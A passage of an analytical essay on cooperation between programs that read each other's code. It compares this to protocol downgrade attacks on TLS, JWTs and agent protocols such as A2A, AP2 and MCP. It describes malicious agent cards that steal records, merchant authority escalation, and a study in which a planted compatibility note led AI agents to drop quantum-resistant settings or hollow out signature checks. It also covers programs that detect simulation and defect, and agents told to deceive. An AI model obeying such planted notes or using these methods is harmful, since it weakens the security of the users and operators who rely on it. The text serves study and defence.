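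In POODLE and Logjam, the browser and the server would have agreed on the strong option on their own, so the attacker had to interfere with their messages. An exploiter in a program game is itself the counterpart, so it can submit a program that the least strict recognizer will accept, without interfering with any messages.

### Valid signatures from a dishonest partner

The two charities' agents, A and B, again have a strict scheme (proof search) and a lax one (a hundred trial games). They sign everything, as the protocol designers recommend, but this time B is the attacker. B can leave the strict scheme off its list, and its signature will still be valid. The two agents then use the trial games, and B sends a program that cooperates in all hundred of them and defects afterwards. A's recognizer accepts the program, so A gets 0 and B gets 4.

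If the counterpart is the attacker, nobody changes a message in transit, so A's check for tampering detects nothing. Downgrade resilience does not rule out this attack either, since it applies only when both parties are honest.

Checking the negotiation more thoroughly would not help. Suppose a third charity, C, is honest and supports only the trial games. C's list looks just like B's, and both signatures are valid. Any rule based only on the negotiation must either turn C away or let B through. B and C differ in the programs they submit, so A has to rely on its recognizer to tell them apart.

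Web users face the same limit. A shop that takes the money and never sends the goods can have a flawless TLS 1.3 connection.

Signatures can still help A afterwards, because A can show other charities the program that B signed, and they may refuse to deal with B. Defecting earns B 4 points instead of 3, so a later loss of more than 1 point would make it unprofitable if B were sure to suffer it. If B expects the loss only a quarter of the time, the loss has to exceed 4 points. This kind of deterrence needs future dealings that B cares about and a name that B can't easily replace, and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has neither.

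*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this attacker in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that AI agents from different organisations can find each other and delegate tasks. The researchers assumed an adversary that logs in properly and follows every rule, with all the optional safeguards switched on. They used language models to turn the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions and to search it for gaps. After checking the results by hand, they kept 11 weaknesses.

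A malicious agent can exploit the agent card, a document in which an agent describes its own skills, by claiming expertise in, say, medical billing. A client finds the card, authenticates and sends confidential records. The malicious agent copies the records and returns made-up results, all without breaking any rule of the protocol. Signing the card would not prevent this, because the signature shows who published the card, not whether its claims are true.

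Lotfi and colleagues confirmed the gap with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy found one when the model included A2A's existing protections, but it disappeared when they added a signed statement about the skill from a trusted third party. They acknowledge that this remedy is limited, because the third party vouches for the skill but not for what the agent does when it runs. They avoided the standard tools for verifying protocols because those tools assume an attacker on the network. They analyzed only the specification and did not attack a deployed agent.

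The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, provides a second example. It lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf, using signed mandates that record what the user has authorised. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a merchant who obtains more authority than the user meant to give. The user asks for a camera for at most $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that such a purchase may need "headroom" of up to $80, and its price tool returns a range from $50 to $80. Part of the shopping agent is supposed to catch such differences, but an update has loosened its instructions, so the user sees no warning and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is genuine, including the user's.

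Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this on a test system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. They therefore showed that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

### Tokens that choose their own test

A flaw in JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) that became public in 2015 is a closer precedent for a dishonest counterpart than TLS, which may be the wrong one. The JWT flaw involves only two parties, and the attacker presents the evidence.

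A website can give its users a JSON Web Token (JWT) when they log in. The browser sends the token with each later request to identify the user. A token has a header, which names an algorithm, a payload with statements such as "user: guest", and a signature. With the common algorithm HS256, the signature is a message authentication code (MAC) computed with a key that only the site has. A user who changes "guest" to "admin" can't compute the new MAC, so the site rejects the token.

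Several widely used libraries verified tokens roughly like this:

```
Verify(token, key):
    algorithm = the name in the token's header
    return check[algorithm](token, key)
```

Tim McLean, who described the flaw on chosenplaintext.ca (2015), pointed out that the library uses the header before it has verified it. Whoever presents the token therefore chooses the test. One of the available choices was an algorithm called "none", which involves no signature at all. The attack needs no cryptography:

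1. The attacker logs in as an ordinary user and receives a valid token.
2. The attacker changes the payload to "user: admin" and the algorithm to "none", and deletes the signature.
3. The library looks up the check for "none". That check has nothing to verify, so the library reports that the token is valid.

The standard included "none" deliberately, for tokens that something else had already verified. Securitum's *JWT (JSON Web Token) (in)security* quotes the standard, which required every conforming library to support two algorithms, HS256 and "none". A programmer could follow the standard and end up with a verifier that accepted any token.

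The flawed libraries resemble the earlier LabelAgent, which ran whichever recognizer the opponent's first line named. They also resemble the copied DUPOC test, because accepting an unsigned token is disastrous unless another check comes first.

McLean described a second attack that worked even though neither algorithm involved was weak. With RS256, a site signs its tokens with a private key and verifies them with a public key, which anyone may know. The attacker writes "HS256" in the header and computes a MAC using the public key as the secret key. The library reads "HS256" and computes the same MAC with the only key it has, the public one, so it accepts the forged token. Removing every weak algorithm would not have prevented this, because the fault was in letting the presenter combine one algorithm's key with another algorithm's test.

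The remedy is to fix the algorithm in advance. According to Threatpost, the maintainer of the Python library added a list of permitted algorithms. In 2020 the IETF published *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, which requires libraries to let the calling program specify the algorithms it accepts, and to use no others. It also requires that each key go with exactly one algorithm. In its simplest form, the repaired check looks like this:

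```
Verify(token, key, expected):
    if the algorithm in the token's header is not expected:
        return Invalid
    return check[expected](token, key)
```

The header still names an algorithm, but the name can now only cause a rejection.

Auth0, which sells login services, published McLean's warning on its own blog in 2015 but later made much the same mistake. CyberCX's *JSON Web Token Validation Bypass in Auth0 Authentication API* describes the flaw in Auth0's authentication service. An attacker who knew a victim's password and user ID could register a new device for the second login step and so get past its protection.

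### Assigning the test in advance

An agent could follow the same advice if it knew which organisation operates the program it is facing:

```
AssignedAgent(opponent, operator):
    if operator's signature on opponent is not valid:
        return Defect
    scheme = assigned[operator]
    if recognizer[scheme] accepts opponent:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The designer fills in the table called "assigned" before any game starts, and might choose trial games for one long-standing partner and proof search for everyone else. A newcomer then gains nothing by writing a program that fools the trial games, because the agent will never use that test on newcomers' programs.

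Here a signature helps against a dishonest counterpart, but only indirectly. It establishes who the counterpart is, and the table then determines which recognizer the agent uses. An attacker therefore has to fool that particular recognizer, where before fooling any of them was enough. The long-standing partner can still exploit the agent, and so can anyone who steals that partner's signing key.

This remedy isn't available in the basic program game, where an agent receives only source code. The agent could sort programs by some feature of their text and give each group its own test, but the attacker writes the text and so can choose which group its program falls into.

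In 2011, most browsers had no such table. A browser accepts a website's certificate if any one of the many certificate authorities it trusts has signed it, much as a multi-scheme cooperator accepts a program that passes any one test. That year an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a certificate for Google's sites. Somebody then used it to intercept the traffic of users who were mostly in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate, even though Google was not DigiNotar's customer. Google's own browser, Chrome, warned users because it contained a list of the authorities that could sign certificates for Google's sites.

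The DigiNotar attacker also fits both descriptions. It sat between the users and Google, but it presented a certificate of its own choice and appeared to the browser as the counterpart.

### Outsiders on the way to an agent

The remedies from TLS would do little to protect an AI agent from a dishonest counterpart, but they may help against outsiders, since agents exchange messages over networks through protocols that have several versions. The following studies bear on whether outsiders could weaken an agent's dealings with an honest partner. They don't test program games, because the agents in them do not read each other's source code.

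The clearest case is another attack on AP2 by Aviv and colleagues. Version 0.2 of the protocol added defences against replay, in which an attacker uses an old authorisation a second time. The attack works like this:

1. A shopping agent looks for a merchant and asks for its agent card. An attacker on the path answers first.
2. The attacker's card contains an address that identifies the version of AP2 in use. It differs from the real one in a single character, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l in "protocol".
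3. The shopping agent compares the addresses only loosely and accepts the card. The address leads to a service that supports only version 0.1.
4. The purchase continues without the newer defences. All later signature checks succeed, because the substitution happened before there was anything to sign.

This is a downgrade in the original sense, because an outsider benefits by deceiving both the shopper and the merchant. Like several attacks on older protocols, it works because the signatures do not cover the step that determines the version. Aviv and colleagues propose a familiar remedy, in which the agent compares the address character by character with a stored value and, if they differ, drops the transaction instead of falling back.

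The attack works only if an implementation matches carelessly and accepts the old version, so a careful implementation would be safe. The evidence is again a demonstration on the researchers' own test system, and they report no success rate. When they tested how easily a scanner could detect the weakness there, checks of the source code and configuration found it in all five runs, while probes of a running agent found it in two of five.

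*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares how four protocols handle old versions. The four are A2A; the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data; Agora, in which agents negotiate their own protocols by exchanging documents that describe those protocols; and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents cryptographic identities.

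| Protocol | Protection against old versions | Expected effect of a return to an old version |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | No fixed versions and no mandatory signatures | Flaws that developers had already fixed come back |
| A2A | Compatible with old versions by design | Old errors return in individual agents, but authentication prevents a wider takeover |
| Agora | Agents may accept outdated protocol documents, and nobody oversees this | Agents communicate insecurely |
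| ANP | Version hints that nobody has to enforce | Negotiation gets worse but still works |

Anbiaee and colleagues judged that none of the four protocols prevents a return to an old version. They relied on specifications and design documents because the protocols were too new for useful records of real incidents. Their one experiment concerned tools with identical names, not versions. They also count cases where an operator reinstalls an old version by mistake, so not every case involves an attacker.

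MCP has changed since then. The Model Context Protocol website lists a version dated 28 July 2026 as current. In this version, every request includes its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support it replies with a list of those it does. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that may be dealing with an older server first tries a request in the new format. If the server returns an error specific to the new versions, the client treats the server as modern and picks a version from its list. If the error is unfamiliar, the client treats the server as old and falls back to the old handshake.

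This follows the same pattern as the retries that made POODLE possible. An attacker who could replace a modern server's reply with an unfamiliar error would make the client fall back to the old handshake. The specification recommends that clients remember their conclusion about the server, so the effect of one successful attack might last a long time. A server that supports both formats would answer the old handshake normally, so the client would have no reason to try the new one again.

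This fallback is less alarming than the one POODLE exploited. When the connection runs over TLS, an outsider must get past TLS to replace the reply. And falling back does harm only if the old version has a weakness the attacker can exploit, as SSL 3.0 did.

A2A has a similar default. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a request to an A2A agent that doesn't state a version counts as version 0.3, even though version 1.0 exists. A faulty or malicious relay could therefore downgrade a version 1.0 request to 0.3 by deleting the line that states the version, provided the relay can read the traffic and the agent supports 0.3. Many agents may support it, because an agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error to older clients, and the usual fix is to offer 0.3 as well. Web server operators kept old versions of TLS for the same reason.

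### Remembering what a partner could do before

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a defence for the period when old and new software have to coexist. Its extension to MCP gives servers signed credentials. Many servers won't have any at first, so clients have to accept servers without them. An attacker between client and server could then strip out a server's credentials, and the client would take the server for an old one.

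Under the proposal, a client records that a server has presented valid credentials and shows a warning if they are missing later. An attacker can then no longer pass that server off as an old one that lacks credentials.

The first connection remains unprotected because the client has nothing to compare it with. The remedy also depends on the user heeding the warning, and a user who has seen many harmless warnings may click through it.

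Maloyan and Namiot report that their extension as a whole reduced the success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios. Those attacks mostly tried to smuggle instructions to the AI model through documents, tools and other servers. The measurements therefore provide little evidence about stripped credentials, and as a defense against stripping, the proposal remains a design.

Remembering what a counterpart could do before could help agents more than the other remedies in this section, because it also works against some dishonest counterparts. Suppose A remembers that B passed the proof search last year. If B now signs a list that contains only the trial games, A has a reason to refuse, even though the signature is valid and nobody has tampered with the list. The dishonest B from the start of this section would have to explain why it had lost an ability. But memory wouldn't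 help A with a counterpart it had never met, and B could start again under a new name.

### A note that changes the settings

All of these defences protect a choice that follows from the parties' settings. An attacker who can influence the settings does not need to tamper with the negotiation. In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) measured how easily an attacker can do this when an AI agent maintains the settings.

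The agent's task was to edit the configuration of an SSH server, which listed the permitted key exchange methods. One of these was designed to withstand future quantum computers. If that method disappears from the list, the server still starts and clients still connect, but someone who records the traffic today may be able to decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists.

The attacker could place text in one document that the agent would read. The text looked like an ordinary compatibility note. It claimed that the quantum-resistant method caused connection failures with older clients and recommended a conventional method until a fix arrived. It did not mention security or tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

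OpenAI's gpt-5.1 removed the quantum-resistant method in all 40 runs with this note and in none of the 40 runs with a neutral document of the same length and style. A program judged the resulting configuration, so the count doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

Those 80 runs used a simulated configuration. In a smaller test with a real SSH configuration file, the note succeeded in 20 of 20 runs. When Han gave the agent ordinary maintenance requests with no attacker, it removed the method in 5 of 180 runs. So the agent rarely made this mistake unless the note gave it a reason to. When the attacker asked openly for the same change with an "ignore your previous instructions" message, the model refused every time.

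Google's gemini-2.5-pro followed the note in 19 of 20 runs, and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 followed it in 0 of 30. Han then tried a different task, in which a script had to verify the signature on a piece of software before installing it. Given a plausible reason to relax the check, claude-sonnet-5 let bad files through in all 20 runs. Each time, the script still contained the line that verified the signature, but the check was in effect the same as "none", a test that everything passes.

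The 40 out of 40 result is also hard to generalise because it comes from one older model and one kind of configuration. An indirect hint worked in only 5 of 20 runs, so the form of the advice mattered too. The real-file test used an old version of SSH whose standard client would not have chosen the quantum-resistant method anyway. The experiment shows that an agent can make this change for a bad reason, but not how often agents do so in practice.

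An instruction that explicitly protected the quantum-resistant method reduced the number of successful attacks from 40 to 0. But Han also tested this kind of instruction against an attack that changed how long keys remain in use, a harm the instruction did not name. That attack succeeded in 23 of 40 runs.

Han does not call this a downgrade attack on a protocol, because every participant in the later connection behaves correctly. Under the formal definition, the attacker has changed one party's configuration before the negotiation begins. The parties then reach the mode their settings specify, and a signature over every message would confirm it.

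As a defence, Han proposes testing the settings whenever an agent changes them. A program starts the server with the old and the new configuration, connects to both, and raises an alarm if the protection has disappeared. Choosing the client for the test is difficult because some SSH clients support only one family of quantum-resistant methods, some support only another, and the newest support both. A client that supports both won't detect the loss of one family, because it switches to the other, and a client that supports only one won't detect the loss of the family it lacks. The test therefore needs at least two clients, and even two may miss a change in the order of preference.

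An agent with several cooperation schemes would need a similar test, with at least one honest partner for each scheme and some known exploiters. After every update, the designer could check that the agent still cooperates with all the honest partners and none of the exploiters.

The counterpart could also write the misleading note. Suppose B can't pass A's proof search, and A has switched off the trial games. B sends A's maintenance agent a message saying that proof search fails with some partners' older software and that the trial games are a good temporary substitute. The maintenance agent switches them back on. B then submits the program that behaves well a hundred times, under its own name and with a valid signature.

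## Whether working recognizers are sound enough to combine

B's program passes A's test because the trial games are unsound. Proof search would have rejected it, but so far proof search is mainly theoretical. Duclaux and colleagues proved what DUPOC would do rather than running it, because checking every proof of up to k symbols would take an impractical amount of computation. Programmers in real contests need tests that finish within seconds. Results from two public tournaments show how such tests fared against opponents whose programmers wanted to beat them.

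### A tournament that random programs won

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each entrant wrote one program in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Every program played every other program once, and each received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose. Each program got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 points and the cooperator got 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected, so nobody could gain by crashing or by making an opponent crash.

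In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Mennen (2013) reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The winner scored 39 points in 20 games. If every entry had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

Luck played a large part. Three of the entries were identical programs that always cooperated, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which brought those three to within 0.06 points of each other and changed the ranking:

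| Entry | Behaviour | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected in every game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, defecting about 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Random, with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

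The random programs lost first place in the reruns, but the reruns did not reward programs that were good at recognizing cooperators. The new top two hardly ever cooperated. A program that always defects gets 3 points from each cooperator and 1 from everyone else, so selbram's 34 points mean that seven of its 20 opponents cooperated with it. Three of those cooperated with everybody and one was the random winner, but others had examined selbram's code first and still cooperated.

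### Cooperating because a word was there, and because it wasn't

SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which Mennen labelled entry U, came last in the tournament and last in the reruns. A participant who went through the programs that had cooperated with selbram's explained in the comments why U was among them. Two of its rules amounted to this:

```
U(opponent):
    if opponent contains "quine":
        return Cooperate
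    if opponent contains none of "quine", "eval", "thread":
        return Cooperate
    ...
```

A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and entrants needed the technique to write programs that referred to themselves. The command "eval" runs another program, and "thread" lets a program stop a simulation that takes too long. U's author may have reasoned that a program with a quine was sophisticated enough to reciprocate, and that a program with none of these words was too simple to be dangerous.

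Neither guess was safe. Selbram's program contained "quine", so U cooperated and got 0. A plain defector contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", so U would have cooperated with that too. U was a small multi-scheme cooperator with two unsound recognizers. Its rules rejected only programs that contained "eval" or "thread" but not "quine", and adding "quine" in a comment would have got any of those programs accepted.

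This is probably the closest match for the story Oesterheld told Filan about a winner that contained the right words and defected anyway. The 2013 winner acted at random. The program by selbram did contain a trigger word and always defected, but it tied for fourth place and came second in the reruns. The story doesn't fit the 2014 tournament either, because its organiser, the LessWrong user tetronian2, let programs simulate each other but not view each other's source code. The story is best treated as a recollection, and U as the documented case.

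Duclaux and colleagues rewrote three other entries from 2013 and proved how they would perform in a library of eight programs. One of them, DBot, defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates. DefectBot doesn't cooperate with itself, so DBot cooperates with it and gets exploited. DBot also defects against its own copy. One entrant admitted in the comments that they had noticed both faults in a program before the deadline and left it unchanged.

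Another of the three, OBot, cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. No program in the library exploits OBot, but it is still unsound, because a program outside the library that cooperates with everyone except OBot would pass the test and then defect against it.

### Simulations that the opponent could detect

The prediction-market site Manifold hosted a later contest with longer games and shorter programs. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* gives the rules and results. Each entry was at most 240 characters of JavaScript. Any two programs played between 1 and 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in 2013, and the organiser, Isaac King, converted each result to an average per round. A program could read its opponent's code and the earlier rounds, and could simulate the opponent with a function King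 supplied. People submitted 62 programs, and 42 remained after 20 were disqualified, many for simple coding errors.

Three of the public entries judged an opponent by its text alone:

- One cooperated with any program that contained "r = 1", the command for cooperating. It scored 55.
- One cooperated with any program longer than 15 characters. It scored 50.
- One cooperated with its own copies and with any program that lacked the word "Math", which JavaScript programs use to act at random. It scored 48.

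A program that always defected scored 57, so all three would have done better without their tests. A program that analysed its opponent's code in more detail did better, coming fifth with 71. The programs in second, third and fourth place relied on fixed responses to particular opponents, which was possible because most entries were public.

The winning program, written by a user called Multicore, scored 85. It was the only one to beat 84, the score every program would have got if all had cooperated. Before each move, it simulated the opponent's current move and the opponent's next two moves if met with two defections in a row. If the opponent cooperated at first and then punished both defections, the winner played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. Otherwise it defected, which let it exploit programs that don't retaliate.

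King's simulation function ran programs slightly differently from the tournament itself, so a program could detect that it was being simulated, for instance by looking for a variable that didn't exist in a real game. It could then cooperate in simulations and defect in the games that counted. One entrant submitted a program that shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected a simulation, which under the rules disqualified whoever had started the simulation. Manifold records that King disqualified one entry "for daring to simulate" another.

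Multicore avoided the flaw by fitting a compressed copy of the tournament's code into the 240 characters, so that a simulated opponent ran under the conditions of a real game. But its test still wasn't sound, because it gave the opponent the source code of a tit-for-tat program instead of its own to avoid an endless chain of simulations. It therefore tested how the opponent treats tit-for-tat, which was also the mistake of the agent with the copied DUPOC test. A program that cooperated only with that exact text would have passed the test and then defected. In a long match the winner would have lost only one round this way, because tit-for-tat retaliates, but in a one-round match it would have lost the whole match.

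Both contests gave entrants reasons to do things that make no sense in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2013 the top scorer received half a bitcoin, so lowering a rival's score was as good as raising one's own. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, which didn't change its own payoff, hoping that opponents that simulated it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. On Manifold, people could bet on the winner and enter up to three programs, and some entries cooperated only with a favourite. Four such programs helped the winner, though Multicore had not arranged this and the top five would have finished in the same order without them. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which program a self-interested player should submit, but better evidence about which tests a defector can pass, because that doesn't depend on the prize.

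### Trying to define a nice opponent

Many of these tests failed because they looked for a feature that cooperative programs usually have, so a natural improvement is to look for the right disposition instead. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* (2026), a forum post, calls an agent "nice" if it won't try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. A program that could recognize niceness directly could cooperate with every nice opponent without long chains of simulations.

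The post's first attempt is short:

```
NiceProbe(opponent):
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Mennen had used much the same test as a sample entry in the 2013 rules. The post defeats it with a program that runs its opponent on an empty input instead of source code. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the program cooperates in return. NiceProbe crashes when it tries to run the empty input, so the program defects. NiceProbe therefore classifies the program as a cooperator, even though the program defects against it.

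Choosing test opponents more cleverly would not fix this, because the program being tested can always see whom it is playing. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about black-box tests in general. If an agent sees only how a program behaves on certain inputs, the program's author can change what it does on every other input without being noticed. They also prove that if both players can always make such hidden changes and nobody picks programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection.

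The post's second attempt inspects the opponent's code instead of running it. It replaces every simulation of the inspecting agent with the answer "cooperate" and checks whether the edited program can still defect. ε-grounded FairBot passes because it defects only when a simulation returns "defect". But a program that cooperates only with opponents that would cooperate with DefectBot also passes. This program simulates the inspecting agent against DefectBot, and the edit changes the result from "defect" to "cooperate". The post fixes this by replacing only simulations in which the agent plays against the opponent itself.

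Two problems remain even if the repair works. First, the inspector rejects a copy of itself because the copy contains no simulation to replace, so two inspectors defect against each other. Second, it accepts programs that run out of time. Suppose an honest program simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if it has no result by then. The edited version has no slow step left, so the inspector classifies the program as nice and cooperates. In the real game, simulating the inspector may take more than a second. The honest program then defects, and with the payoffs used elsewhere in this comparison it gets 4 and the inspector gets 0, although neither programmer wanted to exploit anyone. A sound recognizer has to establish what the opponent will do, which can differ from what its programmer intended.

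### Language models as readers

Language models can read code whose author used no agreed phrase or format. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measured how well they do this on 239 programs that people wrote for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The model had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% when they replaced all names with random strings. Mistral Small, a weaker model, improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code when prompted to reason step by step. Programs that acted at random were harder to predict.

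These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But a perfect score would not make a model a sound recognizer because, like NiceProbe, the benchmark tests how a program treats CooperateBot, not how it treats the agent that has to decide. The benchmark's programs also came from a public library, and the programmers weren't trying to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins. After each match they could read the opponent's program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o, another language model, classified the resulting programs. Programs meant mainly to mislead were common only among the agents told to deceive where it helped, and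 those agents didn't earn much more than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive lost only a few points to the others.

This result gives only limited support for relying on code-reading programs, because the programs did little code-reading after the first match. Each match had ten rounds, so a program could protect itself by retaliating, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. In a one-shot game, an agent that misreads its opponent has no later round to respond in. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model rewrite its program in response to the opponent's code, using payoffs and software tests as feedback. They report success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the problem is to find a joint plan, so their results provide little evidence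 about exploitation.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with nine strategies, each a short text in plain English. In each round, one strategy decided whether to split a sum equally with another or keep it all. Every strategy faced every other in both roles, as well as its own copy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the deciding strategy would do. Two other models repeated all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78.

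Despite this agreement, several cautious strategies were exploited. One of them, Anti-exploiter, shared with any strategy that seemed cooperative or kind. This included Cooperation coalition, which takes from anyone who shares with exploiters. The judge decided that Anti-exploiter does so, and Cooperation coalition therefore kept the whole sum when its turn came. Cooperation coalition also kept the whole sum when it played a strategy that shared with any opponent whose copies would cooperate with one another. Both outcomes could occur without any error by the judge, because Cooperation coalition shares with its own copy and two other strategies and so can seem cooperative, even though it takes from the remaining six.

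Mirror used a better test. It shared if and only if the other strategy would share with Mirror, and no strategy exploited it. This is a plain-English version of DUPOC's test, and it came first. But two Mirrors could just as consistently both refuse to share. Löb's theorem rules out mutual refusal between two copies of DUPOC, whereas the outcome between two Mirrors depended on the judge, which happened to favour sharing. The setup was also forgiving because the model that read a strategy also decided how it would act, so no strategy could behave differently from its text.

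### How far the proofs reach

None of the tests in these contests and experiments comes with a proof of soundness, and several are known to be unsound. The proved results apply to agents such as DUPOC, which are too slow to run as written. Glass concludes that formally verifying a program by a hostile author is "hopeless in practice". That may be true, but an agent that defects by default needs proofs only about programs whose authors want it to cooperate, and those authors can write simple code and help with the proof.

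The slow part of DUPOC is the search for a proof. An agent could skip it if the counterpart submitted a proof along with its program, because the agent would then only have to check the proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that language models can already help write formal proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of their Lean project in about two months. The researchers didn't have to trust the models, because Lean rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. A recognizer that worked this way would be as sound as its checker and axioms, even if the model that wrote the proofs were often wrong.

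The proved statement would still have to match the real game. It would have to refer to the whole agent, which the test in Multicore's program does not, and include the time limit that the honest but slow program runs into. It would also have to be about the program that actually plays. Duclaux and colleagues give an example of an agent that knows only which programs it might be facing. It can prove that enough of the likely ones cooperate and still lose to an opponent that isn't among them. A counterpart that consults a language model before acting would be harder still, because the proof would have to cover what the model might answer.

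Recognizers that check proofs of this kind could be combined freely. But suppose a designer also wants to cooperate with honest counterparts that can't supply a proof, and adds a language model that reads their code and decides whether to cooperate. A hostile author would then submit no proof and write a program to mislead the model.

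## Whether a counterpart can pick the terms that suit it best

An agent that accepts only checked proofs would reject that author's program, but it would still accept a counterpart that really cooperates while insisting on its own terms. This problem cannot arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome, worth 3 to each player. Joint projects usually have several, and the partners often prefer different ones.

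### Two sound schemes with different terms

Suppose two charities want to run a vaccination campaign together, and their programs can establish cooperation under either of two schemes, each with a standard contract. The first charity's program is the agent, and the second's is the counterpart. Under scheme A the campaign starts in the region that matters most to the first charity, and under scheme B it starts in the one that matters most to the second.

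| Outcome | Agent | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 4 | 2 |
| Scheme B | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | 1 | 1 |

Both recognizers are sound, so every program they accept will carry out its contract. If both sides support both schemes, they can toss a coin to choose one, which gives each side an average payoff of 3.

The counterpart's designer can do better by removing scheme A from the program before submitting it. Scheme B is then the only one the two sides share, so the counterpart gets 4 and the agent gets 2. Neither side has defected, and the agent still gets more than it would without a deal, so this isn't exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma sense. But the agent gets one point less than it would with the coin toss, because it accepts either scheme.

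A signed list wouldn't reveal the omission, and neither would reading the source code, since the code for scheme A is no longer there.

So the two designers are playing a game of their own before the programs ever meet:

| | Counterpart supports both | Counterpart supports only B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent supports both | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Agent supports only A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Let q be the probability that the counterpart's designer assigns to the agent supporting only A. The counterpart then expects 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q if it supports both schemes, and 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q if it supports only B. Hiding scheme A is better whenever q is below 1/2, and the gain is largest against an agent that is known to be flexible. If both designers hide a scheme half the time, neither can gain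 by changing, but each gets only 2.5 on average and a quarter of the meetings end without a deal.

### Agents trained to different standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of conflict with agents that learn by trial and error and don't read each other's code. One game is a repeated, lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky. The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total payoff and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, so a reasonable designer could train an agent to aim for either.

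In the other bargaining game, a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only by stepping on them together, and each player can take other coins only if they match that player's colour. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total but favours one player. An agent that also cares about equality would let the disadvantaged player take some coins alone.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and a simpler coin game, the agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In the coin game, some agents mistook their partner's standard for defection and punished it.

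As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable standards. Such a "norm-adaptive" agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to follow a different standard, the agent picks again from its set, and it punishes only what it takes to be real defection. The scores below are for the bargaining version of the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation broke down, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

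| | Partner accepts highest total | Partner accepts equality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Agent accepts equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one pairing of standards broke down. When the players swapped standards, they scored 0.92, probably because each was then following the standard that favoured the other. In the pairing that broke down, one flexible player was enough to repair most of the damage.

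However, an agent that accepts either standard will follow equality whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Stastny and colleagues call this exploitability, a wider use of the word than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and argue that designers cannot avoid it altogether. An agent that insists on its own standard against an equally stubborn partner can get at most what it would have got by giving in, which is 2 in the campaign example. An agent built to do better than this against many kinds of partner gives some of them a reason to exploit it.

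The scores measure how well each pair did together, so they don't show how much the flexible agents gave up. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable standards by hand.

### Renegotiating after a failed agreement

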